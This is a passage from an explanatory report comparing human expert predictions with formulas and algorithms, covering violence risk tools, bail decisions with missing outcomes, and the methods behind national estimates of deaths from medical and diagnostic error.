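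The models were, however, better calibrated than doctors in all four studies that compared their calibration. If a well-calibrated doctor gives 100 patients a 20% risk of dying, about 20 of them die. A doctor can rank patients well by risk without being well calibrated, but calibration matters when a decision depends on how large the risk is, such as whether an operation is worth its dangers.

Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies as at high risk of bias, so a difference of 0.02 in either direction means little. Still, these results are a good reason not to apply the 10% average from Grove's studies to a modern hospital. Doctors who examine patients in person may notice things that a rule leaves out, and in emergency care they often find out within hours whether they were right.

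### Where the experts lose accuracy

Experts can predict badly because they give facts the wrong weight or because they apply their own weights inconsistently. Psychologists separate these causes with the lens model equation:

*r* = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²).

Here *r* is the correlation between a judge's predictions and the outcomes. *Re* measures how well the best linear formula, a weighted sum of the facts, predicts the outcomes. *Rs* measures how closely the judge's predictions match a second weighted sum, fitted to those predictions. *G* measures how well the two formulas' predictions agree. *C* represents any knowledge that neither formula captures, so a judge who was good at spotting broken legs would have a high *C*.

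Suppose *Re* is 0.7, *G* and *Rs* are both 0.8, and *C* is 0.08, the average in earlier research. The judge's predictions then correlate with the outcomes at 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.48, while the best formula reaches 0.70. Researchers can build another formula that copies the judge's weights and applies them consistently. It would reach *G* × *Re*, or 0.56, which is higher than the judge's 0.48. Psychologists call replacing the judge with this formula "bootstrapping".

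Measurement error complicates these figures because an imprecise measure of the outcome, such as a supervisor's rating, can make experts look worse than they are, as wrong labels do. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) corrected for this and similar problems in 31 studies, covering 49 judgment tasks in fields such as medicine, business and education. It excluded studies in which judges received feedback.

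The corrections raised the estimates of what the judges knew, which the raw figures had understated. But they also raised the estimated benefit of bootstrapping, so better measurement does not remove the experts' disadvantage. The corrected figures should be read with some caution because one correction allows for the judge's own unreliability. That makes sense for estimating how much a doctor knows, but the patient gets the doctor's actual judgment, which is affected by that unreliability.

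### Predicting violence

This research has influenced courts most on the prediction of violence. In 1974 Bruce Ennis and Thomas Litwack compared psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness to "flipping coins in the courtroom". John Monahan reviewed the five existing studies in 1981 and concluded that clinicians were right at most one-third of the time. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association cited such findings to the US Supreme Court and argued that psychiatrists should not testify about a defendant's long-term dangerousness, but the Court rejected the argument.

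The one-third figure covers only the people clinicians expected to be violent, so it does not show that they did worse than chance. Suppose clinicians predict that 150 of 1,000 patients will become violent, and 50 of those 150 do, along with 50 of the other 850. The clinicians are wrong about two-thirds of the patients they picked, but those patients are still more than five times as likely to become violent as the rest. In 1994 Douglas Mossman reanalysed the early research with a method that takes both groups into account, and found that clinicians were modestly better than chance.

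Risk tools have the same difficulty with rare events. According to Palo Alto University's summary of a 2012 meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues, only 41% of the people whom violence-prediction tools classed as high risk went on to offend violently. The samples differ, so 41% is not properly comparable with one-third, but it is a more useful standard for judging the clinicians than 100%.

By 2010 researchers had developed more than 400 risk tools, and many agencies had adopted them, believing that tools beat unaided judgment. Viljoen and colleagues (2021) examined the evidence for this belief and found nine systematic reviews. Six of these drew a conclusion, and all six favoured structured methods. But none of the nine had directly compared practical risk tools with unstructured judgment. Most had used statistical models built for research, or had compared results for tools in some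 studies with results for clinicians in others.

They then examined 46 of the original studies behind those reviews, with 11,174 participants. Two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had a high risk of bias. Only 12 studies tested people and a risk tool on the same sample. Another 9 used a research model, usually one that no one had tested on new cases, and 25 tested only the people.

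Many of the studies did not measure people's predictions either. In 41% of them, researchers inferred the prediction from a legal decision, treating a recommendation to release someone as a forecast that the person was safe. Another 26% used other substitutes, such as whether a patient had completed treatment. Only a third recorded what an assessor thought the risk was. If a sentence is nearly over, a board may release a prisoner it considers dangerous, and it may keep one it considers safe because the crime was terrible. Scoring such decisions as predictions will usually make the decision-makers look like worse forecasters than they are.

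This was a serious flaw in the human baseline, but correcting it did not reverse the result. Several of the same researchers later ran a preregistered meta-analysis restricted to direct comparisons, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which covered 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments. Scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for risk of bias, and it held across populations, settings and ways of measuring reoffending.

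With that many judgments, even a small advantage could be significant. The American Psychological Association described the advantage as "modest" in a 2011 court brief. The tools' record may also be inflated. According to a 2013 analysis that Palo Alto University cites, studies by a tool's designers have reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies have.

The newer result also concerns a slightly different question from Meehl's. A risk tool specifies which facts to collect as well as how to combine them, and either could explain its advantage. With some tools, known as structured professional judgment, the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then decides the overall risk without a formula. Jay Singh and colleagues reviewed 68 studies in 2011 and found that these tools predicted violence about as well as purely actuarial ones. If that is right, much of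 the benefit comes from having assessors consider the right facts, and a checklist may provide most of it. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found a larger advantage for actuarial tools in predicting sexual offences, but few studies had compared the two types directly.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr raised a different objection in 2014, arguing that there was no persuasive evidence that tools predict reoffending better than *judges* do. How well psychologists and psychiatrists predict may not show how well judges do, since judges see different information and decide for different purposes.

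### What carries over to language models

Grove and colleagues counted a procedure as mechanical if its predictions were exactly reproducible, and the studies they collected included a few early uses of artificial intelligence. But most of the successful rules were short formulas, often fitted to hundreds of people whose outcomes were known. Software that learns from recorded outcomes, such as an algorithm for bail decisions, is fairly similar to these formulas, although the records may be incomplete.

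A general-purpose language model that reads a case file and estimates a risk is less like these formulas. Usually no one has fitted it to outcomes for that prediction. It weighs the contents of the file in ways that no one has written down, and it may give a different answer on the next run. In Meehl's terms this resembles clinical prediction at least as much as mechanical prediction, so the 63 comparisons that formulas won are not evidence that a language model would beat the same experts. Language models need to be tested separately, and researchers have begun to test them against doctors.

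The older research suggests that a simple formula would be a better baseline for those tests than experts alone. If doctors are right 60% of the time and a language model 68%, a test that compares only the two would show the model ahead by 8 points. But if a five-item formula is right 70% of the time, the hospital should use the formula, which costs almost nothing and which anyone can check by hand.

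A language model could also work with a formula instead of replacing it. Wittman's scale required someone to judge 30 items from interviews and records. A model might fill in such items from a patient's notes, and the formula would then combine them. The model might also detect a "broken leg", a decisive fact in the notes that the formula omits. To find out whether its exceptions are better than the experts', researchers would have to record each case in which the model's prediction overrides the formula's and count how often the model is right.

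## Judges' errors inferred from past bail decisions

The comparisons between experts and formulas depended on knowing how each case turned out. Bail records don't show this for every case. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. If the judge chooses jail, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

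Some of the best-known evidence that algorithms outperform judges comes from records of past bail decisions. The researchers had no record of the judges' predictions, so they inferred the judges' errors from which defendants the judges released and which they jailed.

### The missing outcomes

Researchers call this problem selective labels because they see an outcome only if the human decision allowed it to occur. In an invented example, a judge and an algorithm each decide which of five defendants to jail, and the right decision is to jail only those who would miss their court date.

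| Defendant | Judge's decision | Algorithm's choice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Release | Came to court |
| B | Release | Jail | Missed court |
| C | Release | Jail | Came to court |
| D | Jail | Jail | Unknown |
| E | Jail | Release | Unknown |

On the three known outcomes, the judge and the algorithm are each right twice. Both chose jail for D, so the comparison depends on E. The algorithm is more accurate if E would have come to court, and the judge is more accurate if not. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

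Records can therefore show what happens when an algorithm is stricter than the human, but not when it is more lenient. This means they cannot show whether an algorithm could safely reduce the number of people in jail, because that depends on defendants like E. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a microlending company. The company could check the algorithm's choice when the algorithm would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, but it had no repayment data for loans that the officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved.

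### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to solve this problem with five years of New York City arrests, about 758,000 of which led to a decision about pretrial release. New York judges differ in how many defendants they release, but the city rotates them through shifts, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. The main comparison has four steps:

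1. Train an algorithm on released defendants to predict, from facts such as the charge and criminal record, who will miss court.
2. Sort the judges by how often they release defendants.
3. Take the people whom the most lenient judges released, and have the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Compare how many of the remaining defendants missed court with how many did so under the stricter judges.

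Suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of those released miss court. Stricter judges release 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 150 miss court. From the lenient judges' 900, an algorithm picks the 100 it rates riskiest, 60 of whom missed court. Jailing those 100 would have left 800 people free, of whom 120 missed court, compared with 150 under the stricter judges. The calculation uses only known outcomes because the algorithm jails only people whom a judge had released.

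This method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation that fills in the missing outcomes using those of similar defendants whom judges released. In that simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the files don't record, the filled-in outcomes are too favourable and the simulation overstates the gains.

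"Crime" is also a loose term here, because the main outcome is failure to appear in court, the only risk New York asked its judges to consider. The study reports that violent and other crimes would fall too. The American Conservative presented the working paper as showing that computers make "far better decisions than judges".

### What judges want and what they know

A judge can disagree with the algorithm without predicting badly. The judge may have a different aim, such as keeping parents of small children out of jail, or may have information the algorithm lacks, such as that the defendant's family has come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some other aims and found that the algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities.

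Judges may also have less respectable aims, such as winning re-election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A temporary improvement in the judges' ability to predict misconduct is an unlikely explanation.

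Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, explains that because Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions, they had to assume that all judges have the same aims and equally good private information. They also had to assume that those aims do not vary with a defendant's characteristics.

Rambachan proves that, without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions can show that a judge predicts badly. If judges may care about every characteristic of a defendant, or if there is no limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court, some combination of aims and private information will always explain the decisions. To test for mistakes, a researcher has to assume that some facts, such as a record of missing court, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. The researcher also has to limit how many of the jailed defendants would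 have missed court, using the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 low-risk defendants, jails 400 and releases 600, of whom 48 miss court. Lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 81 miss court. Even if the 100 they jailed would all have missed court, the total would be 181. Subtracting the first judge's 48 shows that at most 133 of the 400 defendants that judge jailed, or 33%, would have missed court.

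Now suppose the same judge also releases some high-risk defendants, and 45% of them miss court. If the judge predicts risk accurately and jails everyone above some threshold, that threshold must be at least 45%. Everyone the judge jails should then have a risk of at least 45%, but the jailed defendants in the low-risk group have an average risk of at most 33%. Better private information can't explain this, because it would only help the judge release people below the threshold and jail people above it.

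Rambachan applied this test to the 25 busiest of 265 New York judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. The result depends on which characteristics the judges may care about for their own sake:

| What judges may care about besides risk | Judges who fail the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures include a correction for false alarms when testing 25 judges. Without it, the test flags 48% to 56% of them. The paper's summary that "at least 20%" of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes refers to five of the 25 busiest. This figure is a minimum because the test can miss small mistakes. It is a share of judges, not decisions, so subtracting an algorithm's error rate from it would be meaningless.

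The test can still misclassify a judge's aims as errors. For example, a judge may release people with jobs because they would lose their livelihood in jail, and none of the four versions allows for that aim. Also, the check that judges saw similar defendants failed for young Black defendants, although the differences were small. Most of the largest inconsistencies involved Black defendants.

The mistakes were concentrated among the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, whom these judges treated as more alike than they were. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm decided only those cases and the same judges decided the rest. Under the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes, this did at least as well as the judges alone, however needless jailing was weighed against missed court dates, and up to 20% better under some weightings. Letting the algorithm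 decide every case did up to 25% worse than the judges under some weightings, possibly because the judges had useful private information about defendants with mid-range predicted risk. These results are a better argument for automating some bail decisions than for replacing judges.

### How the test conditions change the human score

Researchers can also obtain a human baseline by asking people for predictions about defendants whose outcomes are already known. Julia Dressel told Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* that she and Hany Farid found no research proving that risk tools were better than people, so they asked, "what's the baseline for human prediction?"

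The 400 online participants in Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) saw only five facts about each defendant: sex, age, current charge, and the numbers of adult and juvenile offences. They correctly predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the risk tool COMPAS. A formula using only two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS, which can use 137, so the small gap between the participants and COMPAS may reflect the tool's limits as much as the participants' ability.

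*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 participants. It varied whether participants got feedback after each prediction, as they had in the original study, and whether they predicted any rearrest or only rearrest for a violent crime, which is much rarer.

| Prediction | Share rearrested | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
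|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Violent rearrest | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

The claimed advantage of COMPAS ranges from 1 to 29 points, although the participants came from the same website and read about the same 1,000 defendants. Without feedback, people greatly overestimated how many defendants would be violent, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare violence was.

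However, someone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime would also be right 89% of the time. The 29-point gap therefore shows how badly the participants judged the overall rate, not how well COMPAS identifies violent people. To test the latter, Lin and colleagues also compared how accurately people and tools ranked defendants by risk.

Extra information made more difference to the rankings by risk. In two other data sets, some participants also read about ten further risk factors, such as employment and drug use. These facts hardly changed the accuracy of their predictions but made a statistical model more accurate. In one of these data sets, 9% of people on probation returned to prison. The half whom participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, an established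 risk tool, included 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the model included 80%.

Courts are more like the harder conditions, since judges see long files and seldom learn what happened to the people they released. But the participants were not judges, and every fact they read was relevant to risk, whereas a real file also contains irrelevant details. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results. The original finding is also still repeated without its conditions. *Psychological AI*, a later paper on algorithm design, states that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers.

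### When judges can overrule the algorithm

In most courts that use a risk tool, the judge can overrule it, so how well judges do when they disagree with it is a more practical baseline. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a tool for years. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate. They estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released more people.

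In this comparison, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference probably came from information that wasn't in the algorithm's data. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. Removing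 every judge's power to override would prevent the weaker judges' mistakes, but it would also prevent the best judges from correcting the algorithm.

A randomised trial can avoid much of the guesswork about jailed defendants. Suppose courts randomly give judges a risk score in 1,000 cases and withhold it in another 1,000. Without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 100 offend. With it, they release 680, of whom 90 offend. If *N* people in each group would offend when released, then 1,000 − *N* would not, and the number jailed needlessly is

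without the score: (1,000 − *N*) − 600 = 400 − *N*;

with the score: (1,000 − *N*) − 590 = 410 − *N*.

The score prevents 10 offences and causes 10 more needless detentions, whatever *N* is. The trial can measure the change in the number of people judges jail needlessly, even though it can't identify any of them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed this method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and applied it to the Dane County, Wisconsin, field trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The risk score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model made them worse.

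This does not necessarily contradict the New York results, because the tools, courts and scoring differ. Kleinberg and colleagues held the release or crime rate fixed, while Ben-Michael and colleagues counted both kinds of wrong decision. Under the second method, an algorithm that ranks people well can still score worse than judges if its cutoff is too strict. As D'Amour explains, such a trial can give only a range for how well an algorithm would perform alone, because nobody knows what would have happened if the algorithm had released people whom the judges jailed.

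In January 2020, Dane County began providing the score for every eligible defendant in custody, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), came four years later.

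Evidence from other courts suggests that tools can influence judges without improving their predictions. In Kentucky, bail judges received only a risk prediction in some cases, and a prediction with a recommendation in others. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. As McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, the predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because following official advice makes the decision easier to defend if something goes wrong.

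Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that these tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. New York has since adopted a new release assessment, which researchers built by analysing more than 1.6 million cases (ideas42, 2021). The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 and found that the tool recommended release without bail or other conditions in 88% of cases. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that judges did not follow the recommendations and were not consistent across races. The inconsistency is troubling, but a low rate of agreement with the tool doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because it is still unknown what the people they jailed would have done if released.

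## How diagnostic error rates are estimated

Medical records usually show what happened to the patient, but seldom whether a doctor made a mistake. To estimate an error rate, researchers have to read the records and judge the care themselves. They often then extrapolate the result to a whole country.

Advocates of medical AI often use these national estimates. Blease, for example, cites over 250,000 American deaths a year, but other researchers put preventable deaths in American hospitals at around 22,000.

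### Four steps to a national figure

Most national estimates follow the same steps:

1. Researchers define an error.
2. They choose a sample of patients' records.
3. Reviewers, usually doctors, read the records and judge whether an error occurred and whether it harmed the patient.
4. Researchers multiply the rate in the sample by the size of the population.

Suppose reviewers read the records of 1,000 hospital admissions and attribute five deaths to errors. American hospitals admit about 35 million patients a year, so applying that 0.5% rate nationally gives an estimate of 175,000 deaths a year. If the reviewers had changed their minds about one patient, the estimate would have changed by 35,000.

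Each step can raise or lower the estimate. A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis, but studies differ on how long a delay has to be before it counts. Largely for that reason, *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) gives a plausible range of 8.4% to 47.7% for the colorectal cancer error rate. A sample of elderly hospital patients will overstate the harm to patients in general, while a count limited to hospitals misses harm elsewhere. Reviewers miss errors that left no trace in the notes, but they may see errors too readily when they know the patient died.

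### The "third leading cause of death"

In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) gave the best-known estimate, about 250,000 deaths, and called error the third leading cause of death in the United States. They used four earlier estimates of how many hospital admissions end in a preventable death.

| Source | Admissions | Deaths linked to harm from care | Share treated as preventable | Preventable deaths per 100 admissions |
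|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGrades, a ratings company | 37 million | Estimated statistically | All | 0.71 |
| US health department's inspector general | 838 | 12 | 44% | 0.62 |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 | 9 | 100% | 1.13 |
| Landrigan and colleagues | 2,341 | 14 | 63% | 0.38 |

The average of the last column is 0.71%. Multiplied by the 35,416,020 admissions to US hospitals in 2013, it gives 251,454 deaths.

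This simple average gives a review of 795 admissions as much weight as an analysis of 37 million. The three record reviews found only 35 deaths in total, and the calculation treats about 23 of them as preventable. That figure includes all nine deaths from the study with the highest rate, because the study did not separate preventable from unavoidable harm.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, object that the record reviews were designed to measure harm from medical care and had no stated method for deciding whether that harm caused a death. They describe an intensive care patient with failing organs who gets a rash from an antibiotic, because of an allergy the hospital should have known about. If the patient dies of organ failure a week later, the hospital made an error, but the error probably did not cause the death.

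HealthGrades instead assigned a share of deaths to complications such as infections and pressure ulcers. But the sickest patients are the most likely to get these complications. In one analysis, patients who caught the gut infection *Clostridium difficile* already had an 8.0% risk of dying, compared with 1.8% for other patients. In the final multiplication, Makary and Daniel applied the average to all admissions, although the inspector general's sample contained only Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, and the most common reason for admission is childbirth.

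About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so the estimate implies that errors cause more than a third of those deaths. Studies in which doctors review deaths directly have usually found that 1% to 3% were preventable. The largest such study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite found 3.6%, which would mean about 25,000 deaths a year. Healthy Debate (2019) gives Shojania's range as 15,000 to 35,000.

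A newer sample shows how unstable the method is. Reviewers examined the records of about 2,800 patients treated at 11 Boston-area hospitals in 2018 and found 222 harmful events caused by error but only one preventable death (Medical Xpress, 2023). Scaling this up in the same way gives fewer than 13,000 deaths a year, an estimate no more reliable than 251,454 because it rests on a single death.

Makary and Daniel acknowledged that extrapolation might limit the accuracy of their figure. They thought the true number of deaths was higher, because records omit some errors and their sources excluded deaths outside hospital. They wanted death certificates to include a question about preventable complications.

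### Reviewing the deaths themselves

*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies in which doctors reviewed random or consecutive hospital deaths. The doctors judged 3.1% of 12,503 deaths preventable (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 4.1%), which would mean about 22,165 preventable deaths a year in the United States. At most 7,150 of these would be among patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months.

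This method is better because reviewers started from the deaths and asked directly whether they were preventable. But the eight studies came from Europe and Canada, and Rodwin told Medical Xpress (2020) that more direct American studies were still needed. Rodwin also suggested that the alarming earlier estimates might have led hospitals to improve, so that fewer preventable deaths remained.

The studies counted a death as preventable if reviewers thought the chance of preventing it was above 50%. This rule can substantially undercount harm. If 100 patients died who would each have had a 20% chance of survival with better care, that care would have saved about 20 of them, but the rule counts none. The rule overcounts when the chance is 60%, because it counts all 100 deaths although better care would have prevented only about 60.

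Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer showed in 2001 how much estimates depend on the exact question reviewers are asked. They had 14 doctors carry out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, excluding patients receiving only comfort care. The last column of the table applies each answer to 715,000 hospital deaths a year, but only as an illustration, since veterans' hospitals are not typical.

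| Question about the same deaths | Share of deaths | Illustrative national toll |
|---|---|---|
| Was the death at least possibly preventable? | 22.7% | 162,000 |
| Was it probably or definitely preventable? | 6.0% | 43,000 |
| With the best care, would the patient have lived three more months in good cognitive health? | 0.5% | 3,600 |

The last row also includes a statistical correction for disagreement between reviewers, so the stricter question does not explain the whole drop. Even so, a headline based on the same records could report either 160,000 deaths or 4,000.

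A reply published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) pointed out that the 6% was close to the 8% in the New York study used for earlier national estimates. On this reading, Hayward and Hofer confirmed the old finding and then added conditions. Whether to add them depends on the purpose of the estimate. An error that shortens a patient's life by two months is still a serious harm, but preventing it would not have saved an otherwise healthy person.

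### Disagreement and hindsight

Doctors who review the same death often disagree about whether better care would have prevented it. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found kappas of 0.10 to 0.50 for the preventability of deaths. At a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need an average of 8 to 17 reviews of one case before it could confidently use the verdict to punish someone or change its procedures.

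Reviewers' errors do not cancel out when preventable deaths are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deaths were preventable. A reviewer recognises 8 of the 10 but also wrongly blames an error for 3% of the other 990, or about 30. The reviewer therefore reports about 38 preventable deaths, nearly four times the true number, because there are 990 deaths to misjudge as preventable and only 10 to miss. If a death counts only when two independent reviewers both blame an error, the total falls to about 7, below the true 10.

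Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, tried to allow for this by having four doctors rate each of 480 deaths in Ottawa. A statistical model placed 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group. Even for a death in that group, a reviewer had a 50% chance of rating it in the lowest quarter of the scale. Kobewka and colleagues concluded that only some of these deaths were truly preventable and nobody could be certain which.

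Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it happened. A faint shadow on a scan looks like an obvious warning to a reviewer who knows the patient later died of cancer. Knowing the outcome can also make a reviewer judge the care more harshly. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of identical care that ended in either a temporary or a permanent injury. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

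Adding reviewers doesn't solve this problem, because they all know the patient's outcome. *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit* reports very strong agreement between two experts who worked separately, but acknowledges that both might have been biased in the same way. Reviewers can also be biased in the opposite direction. The APSF reply suggests that many doctors disliked the published death tolls and wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad.

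### Twelve million adults a year

The usual estimate is that diagnostic errors outside hospitals affect about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, each year. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, derived this estimate mainly from a year of primary care visits in two health systems. They defined an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available, so failing to recognize a disease with unusual symptoms did not count as an error.

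To find errors efficiently, researchers used software to pick out visits that were followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital stay or an unscheduled return. Two reviewers then examined samples of these visits and of ordinary ones.

| What followed the visit | All visits | Visits reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital stay | 1,086 | 674 | 141 | 227 |
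| Unscheduled return | 14,777 | 669 | 36 | 795 |
| Neither | 193,810 | 614 | 13 | 4,104 |

Four-fifths of the estimated errors come from the 13 errors in the bottom row. Given the sampling error in that row alone, the national total could be from roughly 8 million to 19 million.

Singh and colleagues divided the estimated errors by the number of patients, which gave a rate of 6.3% a year. This assumes each error happened to a different patient. Per visit, the rate was about 2.4%. They then allowed for adults who don't see a doctor in a given year and added a small number of missed cancers, which gave a final estimate of 5.08% of all adults.

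They also estimated that half of the errors, affecting 6 million people, had the *potential* for severe harm, but warned that this did not mean all these patients would suffer it. Later citations sometimes omit this warning. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a 2025 study of Medicare patients, cites the 12 million errors "with nearly half causing serious harm".

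The difference between potential and actual harm could be very large. Six million people is about 2,500 in every 100,000 American adults. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* estimates that English primary care has 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year, about 60% of them due to diagnostic error, or about 21 per 100,000. Differences in country and method are unlikely to account for a gap of more than a hundredfold.

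### The dispute over emergency departments

In 2022 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published a review, led by David Newman-Toker, of diagnostic errors in emergency departments. It estimated that 5.7% of visits involved a misdiagnosis. At 130 million visits a year, this comes to 7.4 million errors, of which 2.6 million led to an adverse event. According to the 2025 Medicare study, these overall estimates came from four small studies, all conducted outside the United States.

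The estimate of about 250,000 deaths a year was based on even less evidence, a single death among 503 patients in a Canadian study of high-acuity areas, where emergency departments treat their sickest patients. One in 503 is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 130 million is 260,000. With only one death, sampling error alone means the national toll could be anywhere from under 10,000 to over a million.

The American College of Emergency Physicians and other professional bodies objected to the review's use of foreign studies, because training and staffing differ between countries, and to how it treated the emergency doctor's job. An emergency doctor has to recognise and stabilise dangerous conditions, and may reasonably admit a patient with "chest pain, cause unknown" for others to investigate. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a 2026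 Swiss study, therefore distinguishes a diagnostic discrepancy, where the first and final diagnoses differ, from an error. A discrepancy is easier to measure, but it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

These objections undermine the national totals more than they undermine the review's findings on particular diseases, many of which had much better evidence.

### 795,000 deaths and disabilities

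Newman-Toker and colleagues used a different approach for their 2023 estimate of serious harm across all US health care. They started from the number of people who get a dangerous disease, then multiplied by the share whom doctors miss and the share who come to serious harm. For stroke, the calculation was:

- 952,000 strokes a year × 17.5% missed or delayed = about 166,000 errors;
- 952,000 strokes a year × 9.8% missed and seriously harmed = about 94,000 deaths or permanent disabilities.

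They repeated this for 15 diseases and then extrapolated twice.

| Part of the estimate | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|
| 15 named diseases, such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer | 403,000 |
| Other vascular diseases, infections and cancers, assuming the same average error rates | 200,000 |
| All other dangerous diseases, assuming they cause 24.2% of serious harms | 192,000 |
| Total | 795,000 |

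The estimated total of 795,000 consists of 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Nearly half of the total comes from diseases whose error rates nobody measured for this estimate. When Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only the main diagnosis for each hospital stay, the total fell to 549,000.

In a journal editorial, *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) say the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, though still alarming. Their main concern is how harm was estimated from errors. All the harm rates depend on five studies containing 1,216 errors, of which 374 (30.8%) led to serious harm. Two of the five were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and people are more likely to remember errors that caused serious harm. Another used voluntary incident reports, which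 probably understate harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues adjusted the 30.8% for each disease using malpractice claims.

It is also unclear how many of these patients a correct diagnosis would have saved. The definition of harm covers anyone who died of, or was left disabled by, a disease that doctors had missed. But strokes also disable people who are diagnosed immediately. To isolate the effect of the error, researchers would need to compare patients whose disease was missed with similar patients who were diagnosed promptly. Newman-Toker and colleagues say the preventable share is uncertain, but they cite evidence that for some diseases, including stroke, patients who are diagnosed correctly at first have much better outcomes.

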